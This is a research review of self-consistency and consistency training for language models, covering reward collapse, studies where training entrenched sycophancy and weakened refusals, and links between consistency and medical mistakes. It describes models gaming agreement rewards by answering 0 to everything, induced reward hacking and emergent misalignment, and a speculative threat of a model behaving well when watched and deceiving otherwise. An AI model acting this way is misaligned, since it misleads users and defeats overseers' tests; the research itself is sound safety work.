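Longer training on more questions has gone less well. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on three sets of mathematics problems. On two, the model's best results matched those of training on the correct answers. On the third, called DAPO, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward suddenly jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final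 answer to almost every question.

This failure differs from the wrong date for the painting because the model doesn't need to hold a mistaken belief. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. On a question about preparing a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, then answered 0. Every sampled answer was 0, so each one earned full marks for agreeing with the others.

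Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to decide when to stop training, before the collapse. This works, but it requires some of the labels the method was supposed to replace. Pres and colleagues suggest preventing such empty solutions with an ordinary reward or a penalty on drift. Shafayat's team used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, and the model collapsed anyway. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to prevent collapse, but a stronger penalty also limits how much the model can improve.

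*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards based on a model's own votes or confidence. All of them improved the model at first and later made it worse. The timing of this collapse depended on the model's initial tendencies, not on the engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial favourite answers were all wrong. This may be why training on a single short test worked so well for Zuo's team.

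*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024) turns the votes into preference pairs, in which a common answer is preferred to a rare one. On school mathematics problems, a second round of training raised the accuracy of the model's single answers by 2.88%, but accuracy with a vote of eight answers stopped improving after the first round and sometimes fell slightly. The second round seems mainly to have taught the model to find in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting.

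### Comparing different versions of a question

Some methods compare answers to related questions instead of repeated answers to the same question, and their results are more encouraging. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the majority answer to a reworded question helps set the target for the original, and vice versa. Training stayed stable where it had collapsed with ordinary majority voting. Just adding the reworded questions to the training set didn't prevent the collapse, so the comparison itself seems to have helped.

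Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, compared answers across languages. The model translated 1,000 English mathematics questions itself and answered them in each language. Each answer's reward was the logarithm of its share of the answers across all languages, so an answer with a 60% share received −0.5 and one with a 5% share received −3.0. If correct answers agree across languages while mistakes differ, this reward favours correct answers more reliably than a vote in one language.

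The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, improved from 55.2% to 76.9% on problems in 11 languages. Smaller models gained less, and scores fell in some languages. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 19.8% to 17.6% in Swahili, and the smallest fell slightly in English. A model could still earn the highest reward by answering 0 in every language. Training lasted only 160 steps, so the results don't show whether longer training would have led to this behavior.

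### Training models that already have a fault

These experiments mostly concern mathematics, where a wrong answer is easy to identify. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training also spreads bad behaviour. They fine-tuned copies of seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each copy one of four faults. Counting repeated runs, this produced 108 faulty models.

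To produce sycophancy, they trained models on examples in which a user proposed the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the assistant agreed. The models then tended to agree with wrong proposals too. For reward hacking, models learned to exploit flaws in a test, for example by writing code that worked only for the cases being checked. For emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes much broader bad behaviour, the training data included reckless financial advice. The remaining fault was a false association between a restaurant review's rating and words such as "ambiance".

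They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five, the model produced its own training answers, for example by choosing the most probable of three candidates, revising a draft, or keeping answers that agreed across different formats. The other two were the methods that Chua's and Irpan's teams had used against hints, which train the model to keep either its answers or its internal activity the same with and without a cue in the prompt. The table shows how often each fault became less common, and the average change in percentage points for the two methods that use cues.

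| Fault | Runs in which it shrank | Change from matching answers | Change from matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| False association | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Consistency training therefore reduced two of the faults, usually increased sycophancy, and had no steady effect on the false association. The evidence that it increases sycophancy is clearer for matching activity than for matching answers. Matching answers reduced sycophancy in 7 of 20 runs, a result that could occur by chance if the method had no typical effect.

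The increase is striking because Chua's and Irpan's teams had used the same two methods to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. An ordinary model usually answers well when the prompt contains no hint, so its answer is a good target, but Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on these clean prompts. This is a little puzzling, because their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, which gives the model nothing to agree with. But the faulty models' answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, and a model could repeat that pattern even where it made no sense.

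### Why did some faults shrink and sycophancy grow?

Africa and Mani first considered the effect of selecting one answer from several. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are faulty and a method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If faulty answers always score higher than good ones, the method keeps a faulty answer 66% of the time. If they always score lower, it keeps one less than 3% of the time. More generally, selection makes a fault more common when higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it.

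In the real models, scores were mostly a poor guide to whether an answer was faulty. The share of faulty answers usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. In one test on reward hacking, taking a single answer worked about as well as choosing among several, or better. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was training on a different set of answers, rather than which answers the method selected.

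A simpler experiment supports this for reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned models on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no comparison or selection, and reward hacking fell by an average of 7.1 points. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, but it rose by 4.2 when the method selected the most probable answer and by 7.8 when the model revised its drafts. So selection and revision seem to affect sycophancy, even though they don't explain the fall in the other faults.

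However, the increase may not be specific to consistency. Africa and Mani found the same pattern when they chose answers with an outside reward model from the Skywork family, a method that doesn't depend on whether the faulty model agrees with itself. In Fein's tests, earlier Skywork reward models often switched to a user's wrong answer, so scoring that favors agreement with the user could have much the same effect.

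Africa and Mani also suggest that a fault survives consistency training if it is stable. Sycophancy should be more stable than reward hacking, because there are only a few ways to tell users they are right but many ways to cheat on a test. They found that the training answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one differed about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but a more direct test would measure how much one model's faulty behaviour changes across the prompts or samples used in training, rather than how much two models differ.

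Ordinary post-training seemed to protect against the increase in sycophancy. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned ones. Developers who use consistency training on a finished chatbot may therefore see much less harm. Results differed in the 70-billion-parameter models, where emergent misalignment disappeared and reward hacking increased, but each experiment at that size was run only once.

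A more general side effect appeared in a separate safety test, where the average score for complying with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. So a method can reduce the fault developers are watching while weakening the model's refusals. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards. Their advice seems sound, although their models were deliberately made faulty and may not behave like a chatbot whose faults arose by accident.

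### Consistent models and medical mistakes

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) studied ten released models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without training them further. It measured the generator-evaluator gap with twelve tests. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question in a separate prompt. In another, it writes an answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, then judges that explanation.

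Because guessing succeeds more often on some tests than others, the researchers converted each agreement rate C into

(C − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the rate expected by chance. Agreeing 80% of the time on a yes-or-no test therefore scores 0.6. They ran 3,951 tests covering 491 concepts and found large differences between models. When they repeated 200 of the tests five times, the result matched the most common one 92% of the time, so the differences don't come mainly from random sampling.

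They then compared these scores with MedMistakes-Validated, a catalogue of realistic clinical cases and errors that models had made on them, as confirmed by doctors. For each model and medical concept, the researchers calculated how often the model repeated the known mistakes. They also measured its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the same concept. Accuracy on these questions averaged 90%.

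More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after controlling for exam accuracy (coefficient 1.116 on the log-odds scale). If a model with a consistency score of 0.5 repeated 20% of the mistakes, the formula would predict about 26% for a model with the same exam accuracy and a score of 0.8. The result was still statistically significant after the researchers accounted for the correlation between results from the same model (p = 0.036), but ten models are a small sample.

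The association holds across models but not within a single model. When the analysis compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. A developer therefore can't use a model's consistency on different medical concepts to tell which ones it is likely to get wrong. Since models from different companies differ in many ways, some other trait could explain both their consistency and their mistakes.

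The test with incomplete explanations is one candidate, because removing it from the consistency score weakened the association substantially, while removing any other test generally made little difference. To count as consistent on this test, a model must write an incomplete explanation and then judge it in line with the instruction it was given. Mancoridis and Hitzig say the test checks whether a model will endorse an answer with too little reasoning behind it. Similarly, in many of the mistakes about triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), the model gives roughly the right advice but leaves out a warning or the signs that should send the patient to hospital. The test and the catalogue may therefore partly measure the same tolerance for incomplete answers.

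The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it is shown will look consistent on some tests and may be more likely to approve its own bad medical advice. So their study is good evidence against choosing a medical chatbot for its consistency, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would cause more mistakes.

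### Differences that should remain

A reward for consistency can also penalize differences that users want. Suppose two people ask a chatbot about mortgages. One has asked it to always recommend a single option, and the other to lay out the options without recommending any. Their replies should differ but give the same interest rates.

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues reply that the consistency function can take such preferences into account. Users with the same preference profile should get answers that agree in substance and follow that profile. Where two profiles conflict, the function should reward each answer for following its own user's profile and penalise it for following the other's. Without this rule, training might push the model towards an average answer that suits neither user. They add that developers should base a profile on what users choose to say and shouldn't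 infer it from traits such as race.

This shows that consistency doesn't have to mean uniformity, but the proposal is untested. It requires a judge to recognise when two profiles really conflict, and Pres and colleagues say only that they believe current models could do this. It also requires a clear line between preferences and beliefs. If the profile of the user who thinks muscle turns into fat includes that belief, a model could flatter the user and still count as consistent.

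### Explanations that persuade the judge

If developers train the consistency function on people's judgements, it can have the same weaknesses as ordinary preference training. Pres and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when raters judge explanations, because a plausible explanation of a contradiction may satisfy them even if it is false. For example, the chatbot that recommended shares for the deposit could claim that its earlier rule applied only to single companies. The two answers would then seem consistent, although nothing in the first suggested such an exception.

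They reply that developers should use human feedback sparingly and not treat it as the final standard. Hosking's raters missed more errors in assertive answers, which is good evidence for the concern, but there is less evidence for the remedy. A language model judge can also be misled, and automatic checks work only for simple answers such as numbers and dates.

### A stable picture of itself

The most speculative objection is that if developers rewarded consistency across a very wide range of situations, a model might learn one compact description of what it is and how it usually behaves. As the number of situations grows, this may be more efficient than storing a separate habit for each. Such a self-model could help the model recognise when it is being trained or tested, because it could connect general facts about AI systems with its own situation. A model with bad aims could then behave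 well under observation and pursue those aims at other times.

Pres and colleagues accept that this could happen, though they say consistent behaviour doesn't strictly require a self-model. Nobody has shown that consistency training produces one. Africa and Mani didn't test for deceptive behaviour, but they expect it to be coherent and goal-directed. If they are right that consistency training strengthens stable faults, it could strengthen deception too.

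One reply is that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report that it intends to deceive. Pres and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models with emergent misalignment did report being misaligned. Hase and Potts's results also give some support, because training made their models much more likely to reveal that a hint had influenced them. But neither case involved a model trying to hide something. Llama's narrowed rules also show that a model can earn a high score for self-description while leaving out the behaviour that matters.

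Another reply is that deception should become harder to maintain as the number of consistency checks grows. This prediction depends on which answers the checks compare. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could give consistent answers in every test. The contradiction would appear only if researchers compared those answers with what the model does when it has no reason to think it is being tested. Pres and colleagues therefore still want developers to test consistency-trained models directly for deception and for awareness of being tested.
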